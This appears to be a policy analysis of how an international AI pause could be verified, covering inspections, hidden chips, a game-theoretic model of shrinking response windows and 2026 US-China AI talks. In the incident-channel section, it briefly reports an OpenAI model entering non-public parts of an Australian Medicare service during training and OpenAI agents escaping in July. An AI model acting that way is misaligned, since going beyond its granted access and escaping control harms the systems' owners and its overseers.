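The obvious problem is that inspectors would learn almost all of a company's secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of them, because employees change jobs, insiders take bribes and hackers break in. This is a fair point about a determined spy agency, but stealing some secrets, late and at some risk, is different from permission to read a company's code every day.

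Choussat and Khoja also compare their plan to the inspections in which American and Russian officials visited each other's bases and counted warheads. But an inspector who reads an AI company's code learns much of what a rival needs, apart from the chips, while one who counts warheads learns little about how to build them. Inspectors with access to whole labs would also learn little about secret military projects outside the companies.

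Without inspectors who can see everything, the safest option at present is to turn the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable as a last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one place. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would allow them to start up again.

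The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much governments would have to sacrifice. Scher and Thiergart agree with Choussat and Khoja that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Governments could verify a pause in 2026 if they were willing either to expose their companies' secrets or to give up much of the use of AI. Purpose-built tools would let them avoid both. A government that had just lived through an AI disaster might accept one of these losses, but one that was only worried probably wouldn't.

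Nuclear history suggests that it is risky to leave this work until governments want a deal. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but it didn't take effect until 1990. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Amodo cites as a model for AI. Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification recommends developing ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up an incomplete system early so that governments can close its gaps quickly when they decide to. Mutual inspection of a single data centre in each country would be a sensible first step.

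### Chips that nobody declared

Plan A assumes that each country will hide as many chips as it can. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips and that monitoring technology for declared sites would take one to two years to prepare. A secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

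The 98.5 percent is much higher than the 78 percent that researchers have traced from public information, but governments could demand records that the public can't see. Astral Codex Ten applies the figure both to the world's chips and to China's, so it is unclear which total the missing 1.5 percent is a share of. If the world has about 20 million chips, 1.5 percent is 300,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China has roughly 2 million. If all the missing chips were China's, they would make up about 15 percent of its total rather than 1.5 percent. This comparison is rough because the two counts may define a chip differently.

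Koopmanschap and Barten are also more cautious. They couldn't rule out that a state actively trying to hide a data centre could conceal one with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

The estimate of a decade depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. If half of the world's chips would be used for AI research without an agreement, a secret project with 1.5 percent of all chips would have 3 percent as much compute as that research. If progress were proportional to compute, the project would need about 33 years to match one year of that research. If progress rose only with the square root of compute, so that four times as many chips made research twice as fast, it would need about six years.

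Plan A could shorten this further, because it would have developers publish most of their methods, which the secret project could read. If the agreement began when superintelligence was only a year or so away, the project might then need well under a decade. But its chips would wear out and be hard to replace, and every extra year would give foreign intelligence agencies another chance to find the project. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that the agencies might fail to find it for a long time.

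Ordinary computers are a smaller worry. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful training run on scattered hardware used AI chips and still reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. Plan A estimates that a state would have to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which it could hardly do in secret.

### Better algorithms and small experiments

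As algorithms improve, a forbidden project needs fewer chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in a little over two years. Satellites stop being a reliable way to detect projects at roughly that size. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for undeclared chips to fail before other kinds of verification do. Inspectors could still track new chips and monitor declared ones even if a violation required few chips, because they would follow each chip individually.

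Research into better algorithms is even harder to check, because a scientist can test a new training method on a handful of chips. The six kinds of verification that Baker and colleagues describe are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for months, so most such experiments would be too small for them. Whole-lab inspection would work better, since inspectors could read about an experiment in a company's work logs, but only at companies they already knew about. Elsewhere, governments would have to rely on interviews, informants and spies. How well these worked would depend on how many people knew about the research and how loyal they were.

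Automation could make some of this research easier to detect. A few human scientists need little equipment, while thousands of AI systems doing the same work need a lot of chips, and inspectors could check how much compute a company used to run them. Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems to refuse any work that would violate an international agreement. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the systems of the time, after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Such refusals would help only if inspectors could confirm which model was running.

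## How long could a pause hold while computing power grows?

Inspectors must catch a breakout while the other side can still respond, and the time available to respond may change during a pause. Even if every developer stopped improving its models, factories could keep making chips, so a state that broke the agreement in its third year would have far more computing power than one that broke it in the first. The economist Gan has modeled the link between this growth in computing power and each side's reasons for keeping a deal.

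The model begins when AI can do all the software engineering in AI research and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get there. Compute doubles every six months, but research speed grows only with the square root of compute, so extra chips alone double it about once a year.

### How long could a leader pause alone?

According to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause", arguing that the Chinese wouldn't. In Gan's model, a leader could pause alone for about a year before a follower six months behind overtook it.

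The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader. Learning closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month:

follower's speed = a + δ × gap

Suppose the follower makes one unit of progress a month, 0.8 by learning and 0.2 through its own research, and is six units behind. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn. Halfway across the gap, it gains only 0.4 units a month from learning, and its total speed is 0.6. Near the end it depends almost entirely on its own research, at 0.2. The time it needs to catch up is

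T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap when the leader stops. Here δ is 0.8/6, or about 0.13, and δG/a is 4, so T is about 12 months.

Gan's full version also lets compute grow and AI speed up research. Its follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from learning and closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month. Gan took the 12 months and the six-month lag as inputs from the AI Futures Project and worked out how much learning would make them consistent, so the model doesn't confirm that China would need a year.

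There is some reason to think China would need less. Gan's follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, or about a seventh as much. Chinese researchers may get less out of each chip, but the gap between a seventh and 1.7 percent is large enough to suggest that Gan's follower depends on the leader more than China would.

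The leader could gain time by making itself harder to copy or by slowing the follower's own research. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Better security might therefore help more than tighter chip controls, although the model doesn't account for how hard either would be. If China relies more on its own research than Gan assumes, chip controls would matter more.

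A leader could also slow down without stopping. It could stay ahead indefinitely by devoting only about 0.9 percent of its compute to improving capability, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But its lead would shrink almost to nothing, leaving it no time to respond to a surprise.

A badly timed slowdown can increase the danger. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent when both countries race. A cap on the leader's monthly risk raises it to 97 percent, because the leader slows down most near the end, when its models are most capable and the follower can catch up having done less safety research. A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers the chance to 29 percent.

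The 29 percent figure assumes that the first country to build AI better than any human expert can also end the danger from the other country's AI. If the other country continues anyway, the risk is 94 percent. A unilateral pause is therefore worth much less if the United States could not protect itself from a Chinese system built later.

A pause that starts late can also increase risk, as Gan finds in a companion paper about a single company, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). An early pause can reduce risk even if researchers learn nothing during it, because the company has more chips when it resumes and passes through the dangerous stages faster. If such a pause starts after month 12.8 of the 18, it increases risk, because the company spends longer running an already dangerous model. This result depends on the danger of training a new model rising only in proportion to speed.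 If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, even an early pause could increase risk.

### Why does the response window shrink?

A mutual pause can last longer than a year without the follower overtaking the leader. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the risk of catastrophe to 27 percent, barely below the risk when the leader pauses alone, but a 24-month mutual pause lowers it to 7 percent. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger.

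The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but the follower could close it faster. If the follower broke the pause at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen models. After one year of compliance it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74, leaving the leader less than half the original time to respond.

Suppose a treaty required detection of any breakout within ten months. That would be fast enough at the start, but if the follower began cheating after a year, it would overtake the leader more than a month before the cheating was detected. A treaty could avoid this by requiring faster detection each year.

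An agreement could also end the pause sooner. If both sides were due to resume development in six months and the side that was behind needed eight months to catch up, it could not overtake the leader before the restart, even if it cheated undetected. Short pauses therefore need less inspection than long ones. Governments that kept renewing a short pause would lose this protection unless they checked for cheating before each renewal.

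### When would both sides keep the deal?

Gan models the choice between pausing and developing AI as a prisoner's dilemma with inspections. Each country values survival at 1. Sole control of advanced AI adds 4, and an equal share of control adds 2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

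| What happens | Calculation | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. The threat to resume is credible, because waiting would leave that country with only 0.6.

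Let m be the average rate at which inspectors would discover a continuing breakout, in findings per month, and w the response window. The chance that they miss it for the whole window is e^(−mw). A country keeps the deal if

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw))

which rearranges to

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w ≈ 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, the monthly detection rate m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout and would have a 32 percent chance of discovering it within the window. That chance is enough to deter cheating because a cheater who is caught loses so much.

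Inspections also can't cost a country more than it gains from the pause. In the example, inspections at rate m cost each country 27 × m, and a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country would accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two limits are equal when the window is 6.89 months long.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings a month needed | Can the deal hold? |
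|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but the burden of inspections would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a race.

This is a low standard of safety. At the minimum rate of inspection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. At the highest rate both countries would accept, it would still succeed about half the time, even at the start of the pause. Lowering its chance to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would accept. A government might accept the deal if it trusted its rival to weigh the odds sensibly, but probably not if it feared a reckless leader.

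### What could make the deal last longer?

The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change | Last month the deal can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | No deal |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
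| The leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | No deal |

Shared safety research makes a mutual pause less dangerous and so more valuable to both countries. To account for this research, Gan lowers the risk during the pause from 10 to 6.8 percent. The lower risk makes cheating less tempting and inspections more worthwhile. An agreement that required safety research would therefore be safer and easier to sustain.

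With cheaper inspections, the example's three-year pause has too little time left after 31.8 months for a breakout to succeed before development resumes, so that figure doesn't mark a breakdown of the deal. With ordinary inspection costs, a two-month delay in restarting shortens the deal by eight months. Developers would therefore need plans for resuming work quickly, even though the other side could see them as preparation for a breakout.

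A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, which is less than the 6.89 months required for the deal, so the deal could not begin. Halving the cost of inspections would make a deal possible, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

China's actual share of compute gives a result between these extremes. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the follower, with a seventh of the leader's compute, would do its own research at about 37 percent of the leader's speed. In Gan's calculations, the deal lasts until month 8 if that figure is 27 percent and until month 2.5 if it is 42 percent. With a more realistic follower, the deal might therefore last well under a year instead of the original 18.9 months. The comparison is rough because national totals include chips used to serve customers and chips owned by competing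 companies.

These results complicate the earlier argument that a deal would be easiest if neither country had a clear lead. Evenly matched countries would each have less time to respond if the other cheated, so they would need better inspections from the first day.

### Would limiting the number of chips help?

Plan A's pause would last five years, more than three times as long as the deal in Gan's main example. But Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold each year, while Plan A would limit its growth. The planned rates that Forethought quotes work out to about a fivefold increase each year from 2030 to 2033, then only a 1.3-fold to twofold increase each year from 2034 to 2040.

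In Gan's main example, compute has grown about ninefold by the time the deal fails. If that is roughly the most growth a deal can withstand, slower growth would make the deal last longer.

| Growth of compute | Time to grow ninefold |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months, as in Gan's example | 1.6 years |
| Doubles every nine months | 2.4 years |
| Doubles every year, the fastest rate in Plan A after 2033 | 3.2 years |
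| Grows 1.3-fold a year, the slowest rate in Plan A | About 9 years |
| Stops growing | Never |

The nine-month rate is closest to recent experience. Epoch AI finds that the amount of new computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that continues, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months. A pause might slow construction because companies would have no new frontier models to train, but customers could still want more computing power to run existing ones.

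By this rough measure, Plan A's five-year pause is possible if compute grows near the slower end of its planned range. But Plan A would pause when AI matches the best human experts, which is much more dangerous than pausing when AI can automate software engineering, as countries do in Gan's example. In Gan's model, research at the expert level is ten times as fast with the same compute. Plan A would also give China more than half as much compute as the United States and publish most research, so a country that cheated would have a much smaller gap to close.

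Under Plan A, there would be about 10,000 times as much compute in 2040 as in 2030. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 could take about a day in 2040. With Gan's square-root rule, it would take about four days.

Plan A relies on its switches for destroying data centres to make such a breakout pointless. Forethought doubts that a government would use them. If the United States cheated, China would have to sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the American ones, and American developers might already have copied their models elsewhere. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent either from rebuilding quickly. In Gan's example, by contrast, a country that discovers cheating gains by responding.

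*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, defends the growth in computing power. It argues that governments can guard chips more easily than algorithms, which could leak to secret projects. Extra chips would also let developers use safer methods that need more computing power, such as models whose reasoning people can read. The article adds that a longer pause isn't automatically better, because researchers may learn less in ten years with weak AI than in five years with strong AI that they can study and use for help. Even so, it cites another co-author's estimate that an international slowdown would have about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or significantly degrading within its first ten years.

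Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories and letting capability rise slowly through better software. This would prevent a build-up of chips that a cheat could use. Governments could also allow more chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy chips that people had come to depend on. These are strong reasons to begin a pause with a strict limit on new chips, although Forethought agrees that progress through software is probably harder to make safe and easier to steal.

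A limit on chips wouldn't be enough if algorithms kept improving. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a fixed stock of chips could do nine times as much after two years. The response window would then shrink almost as fast as in Gan's original example, which is another reason for the research limits in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

### How far can these dates be trusted?

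The basic mechanism is convincing. If the gap between two countries stays fixed while both become able to do research faster, the follower needs less time to catch up. Gan gets nearly the same date, month 19.1, when full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18. In every version where the countries have any time to respond at the start, they have less time after two years.

But the mechanism works only if a cheating country can use the growing stock of chips. Gan's follower breaks out with its whole national programme. If inspectors could see what declared chips were doing, a secret project would have to rely on undeclared ones, whose number might not grow at all. Plan A cites a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. Good monitoring could therefore make the window shrink more slowly, as well as detect cheating. It would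 help less if a country openly expelled the inspectors and used all its chips.

The dates are much less reliable, because Gan chose the values and monitoring costs without evidence. The game also uses lower risks than the model's main scenario. With the main scenario's figures, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but the deal can hold only until month 10.4. If full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, avoiding a race is worth less and the deal lasts 0.1 months.

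The leader might cheat too. Gan assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the deal ends at month 12.4. China would have good reason to worry about this case, because the United States has more chips and would already be ahead.

However, a follower that overtakes the leader's frozen models may still lose the race. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower breaks out at the start and passes the leader, which waits the full three years before restarting. The leader still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6, because it does research much faster. The breakout is therefore dangerous only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to launch cyberattacks. Otherwise, the shrinking window is a much smaller problem for the leader.

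Gan counts the money and other resources spent on inspections but not what a country loses by revealing its secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. In the main example, no deal could begin if the total burden of inspections were about 75 percent higher. The burden might easily be that high for countries that feared inspectors could be spies.

In the model, inspectors' findings are also always true and public. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that governments would instead face a panel of experts who disagreed about whether anyone had broken the rules. A false alarm could restart the race, and a long argument could use up the time available to respond. Repeated renewals might help, since each country would have future cooperation to lose, but Gan doesn't model them.

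Even when inspections are cheap and fast enough for a deal to work, racing remains an equilibrium, because each government does best to race if it expects the other to. The two governments could therefore fail to adopt a workable deal because they don't trust each other enough.

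## Are the United States and China moving towards an agreement?

The United States and China talk about AI more than they used to, but by early December 2026 they had not agreed to limit its development. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times that year. Their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an understanding about military decisions, but none of these steps would slow the training of AI models.

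### From Geneva to the White House

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. They exchanged concerns but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. On the ladder of agreements described at the start, this is a shared red line. Neither side had to give up much to accept it, and neither could check the other's command systems.

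Trump's administration took more than a year to start its own talks. In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a report from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, citing China's commerce ministry. The American side had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security in talks before the summit.

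Discussing AI in the trade talks brought the subject to officials who already met regularly, but it also linked the AI dialogue to tariff negotiations. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue might stop too.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments published separate summaries afterwards. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are nearly identical on AI. Each announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

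The two governments' accounts differed mainly on the name. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, which it said both leaders had agreed to adopt. The Chinese summary still called the technology AI. The name matters little, but the White House seems to have claimed more agreement from Xi than Beijing was willing to put in writing.

Neither Trump nor Xi wanted to go further. Both had rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the talks must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

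### What could the incident channel do?

The channel is a hotline, the most limited form of agreement, and it still lacks rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, it was also unclear who would staff it and what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

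An incident in Australia shows why a hotline could be useful. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of a government Medicare statistics service during an internal training exercise in June 2026. If a model did this to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or an American cyberattack. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that governments could misread a technical event as an attack because they have no shared criteria for reporting such events.

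Suppose Chinese officials think an incident is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They expect the United States to report 90 percent of accidents promptly over a hotline, but also to pass off 30 percent of attacks as accidents. An alert would raise their estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to 75 percent, and silence would lower it to about 13 percent. A hotline can therefore make an unreported incident look more like an attack.

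That is dangerous if American officials are silent only because they don't know about an accident. If developers told officials about accidents so slowly that officials could report only 45 percent of them in time, and China knew this, an alert would raise the estimate to just 60 percent. The hotline therefore depends on companies reporting incidents to their own governments. Existing state laws would not have required OpenAI to do so when its agents escaped in July.

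Even a good hotline would deal only with misunderstandings. It wouldn't help with the commitment problem.

### What happened in Shenzhen?

Both governments left the details for November. People involved in the Chinese negotiations said there had been too little time in September, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* describes three topics for the next round. The two sides would work out a common way of classifying AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They would also settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what to do if one side failed to report. The third topic was China's wish to include more countries in AI governance.

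The second topic is the most promising because a reporting deadline with consequences would be a real obligation. The third conflicts directly with Kratsios's warning about global governance.

Bessent described a somewhat different agenda on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods could be a first step towards testing standards, the third rung of the ladder, but wouldn't oblige anyone to use the methods. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary mentioned neither testing nor human judgement.

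It is unclear whether the November round took place. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the governments hadn't announced a date for the round. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted that meeting as the round. But Trump and Xi spoke for only about an hour and also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran, so they could hardly have settled the rules for reporting incidents.

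*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions no separate session. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and wanted AI to remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

The next day, Bessent gave a more specific account, telling the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention this agreement.

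Xi may well have said something close to it. He had accepted human control over nuclear weapons in 2024 and called for human control of AI in September and November. But only one side has described the understanding, so it would be easy to disown later. Its terms are also vague, since a commander who approves hundreds of AI-selected targets in a few minutes is arguably "involved".

Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It is also in tension with the Pentagon's refusal to promise Anthropic that it wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could say it objects to a supplier setting the rules, not to the rules themselves, but Chinese generals would still have reason to ask which position guides American forces.

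| Date | Result | Status | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Held, with no joint statement | Below the first rung |
| November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Announced by both governments | Shared red line |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue | Announced by both governments | Below the first rung |
| September 2026 | Incident channel | Announced by both governments, without public rules | Incident hotline |
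| November 2026 | Exchange of testing methods | Expected by the American side | Possible step towards testing standards |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in major military action | Reported by Bessent | Shared red line, if China confirms it |

### Chip controls before the summit

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. According to the White House, the developer of Kimi K3 had got round earlier controls this way.

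The United States and China have taken small steps towards cooperation on AI, but through 2025 they had not reached a binding agreement to limit its development. Their governments held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025, the Trump administration published an AI plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and China proposed a new global organization for AI cooperation days later.

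The restrictions leave the United States with less to offer in the short term. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip China may buy under licence, but Bessent said Chinese orders were sparse because China was trying to build its own chips. Permission to buy more H200s would therefore be a weak concession. China might care more about newer chips, chipmaking equipment or rented computing power, and Washington had just restricted the last of these.

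A new restriction can also become a bargaining chip, since a government can offer to lift it. Bessent, the official most closely associated with the dialogue, didn't present this one that way. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *MAD problem* reports that in April he told the *Wall Street Journal* that if America didn't win in AI, "it's game over". A government that sees the race this way has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance alone is not enough to secure cooperation.

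### What does China want?

China's official position is that the two countries should cooperate on AI and keep developing it. In September, Xi told Trump that the right course was to "draw on each other’s strengths, not guard against each other" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). This sounds like both a complaint about export controls and an offer to cooperate. A few days later, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

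Chinese leaders talk about AI safety. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites a January 2025 speech at Davos in which Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't accelerate confidently. The comparison supports testing and emergency procedures better than it supports a pause, because it assumes the aim is still to move fast.

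Beijing also wants a wider forum than Washington does. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance. At the same conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). More participants would give China more allies in any argument about who may own advanced chips, but would also make a detailed agreement slower to negotiate.

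China's main worry is that limits on AI would lock in an American lead. Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior rival. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century have made officials wary of deals that could leave the country in second place. Some also fear that requests to share safety data are a way to steal Chinese technology.

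Recent American policy has reinforced this suspicion. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Guancha.cn's interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, describes in its introduction nearly a decade of American attempts to contain China's high-technology industries, beginning with restrictions on Huawei. A reader who accepts this history will probably see a proposed limit on AI as the next restriction.

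Other Chinese commentators assume the opposite. Asia Times reported that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Both views lead to advice against limits, which would either keep China behind or stop it just as it was catching up.

How much of the American lead in compute a deal would preserve depends on how negotiators write the limits. Suppose the United States has seven units of compute and China has one, roughly their shares of recent growth. If both stopped adding chips, the ratio would stay at seven to one. If both were capped at seven units, the United States would stop immediately while China caught up. Chinese negotiators would object to the first rule and American negotiators to the second. A compromise might let China grow to three or four units, but the negotiators would have to decide openly how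 much of the American lead to preserve.

Model performance and spending give China different reasons to accept or refuse an agreement. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Euronews argues that a country catching up this quickly doesn't usually agree to slow down.

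The spending gap is much larger. In written testimony to Congress, the Brookings researcher Chan said that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each American company planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. If progress depends mainly on compute, China could gain from a deal that limited how quickly both countries added chips.

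China also has reasons to talk even if it doesn't want limits. After the May summit, the American think tank CSIS wrote in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing seemed to want to extend the trade truce, gain time and avoid new tariffs and export controls. Regular meetings about AI could help it do all of this without producing an agreement.

### Efforts without Washington and Beijing

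Other governments have agreed to more than the United States and China have. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". These commitments belong on the hotline and testing rungs, but the Paris Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

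The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. OpenAI and Anthropic can follow it without the US government's permission, so it could affect some of the most advanced models. But a promise by these two companies gives the Chinese government no information about what Google or the Pentagon is doing, and it doesn't require any Chinese developer to do anything in return.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The proposal can't yet be placed on the ladder because governments would still have to decide what the framework should require. Even if they met his deadline, they would finish in late 2027, shortly before company leaders expect AI research to become fully automated.

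The call fits China's preference for broad participation better than American policy. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. That position leaves room for a narrow deal with Xi, but very little for an international body with its own powers.

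### Is there political support for limits?

American voters are more worried about AI than their president is. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64 percent said that AI was developing too fast. The question was about speed, so the result shows unease rather than support for a treaty. Someone who wants AI to slow down may still object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or to slowing down if China might not.

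In the week of the Washington summit, some members of Congress responded to public concern by proposing sweeping restrictions on AI, including a ban on superintelligence. The heads of several leading AI companies had also called for slower development that month. But Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Much of the public would probably support a deal with China, but public concern hasn't yet persuaded Trump to seek limits.

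Political will is harder to judge in Beijing, where Xi doesn't face competitive elections and public debate about national security is restricted. His repeated statements about human control show that he is willing to discuss the danger. His government hasn't said that it would slow Chinese developers down if American ones slowed down too. Saying so would be much stronger evidence of political will.

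### Narrow deals, or an opening for more?

Many analysts expect small steps. Chan thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could obstruct even those. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Straits Times that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Chen thought the two governments might start with easier subjects and build trust from there.

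That approach works if the easy agreements lead to harder ones. Soybean sales may improve relations, but neither government learns how to inspect a data centre from them. An exchange of testing methods would be more useful preparation, because the experts who took part could later help design the checks for a stronger agreement.

Some observers see more room for a deal. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025), written well before the 2026 summits, argued that Trump could strike an AI deal with China and make it part of his legacy as a peacemaker. Trump seems to value his relationship with Xi. He told Xi in Shenzhen that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". A president with a reputation for being tough on China might also find it easier to win domestic support for concessions.

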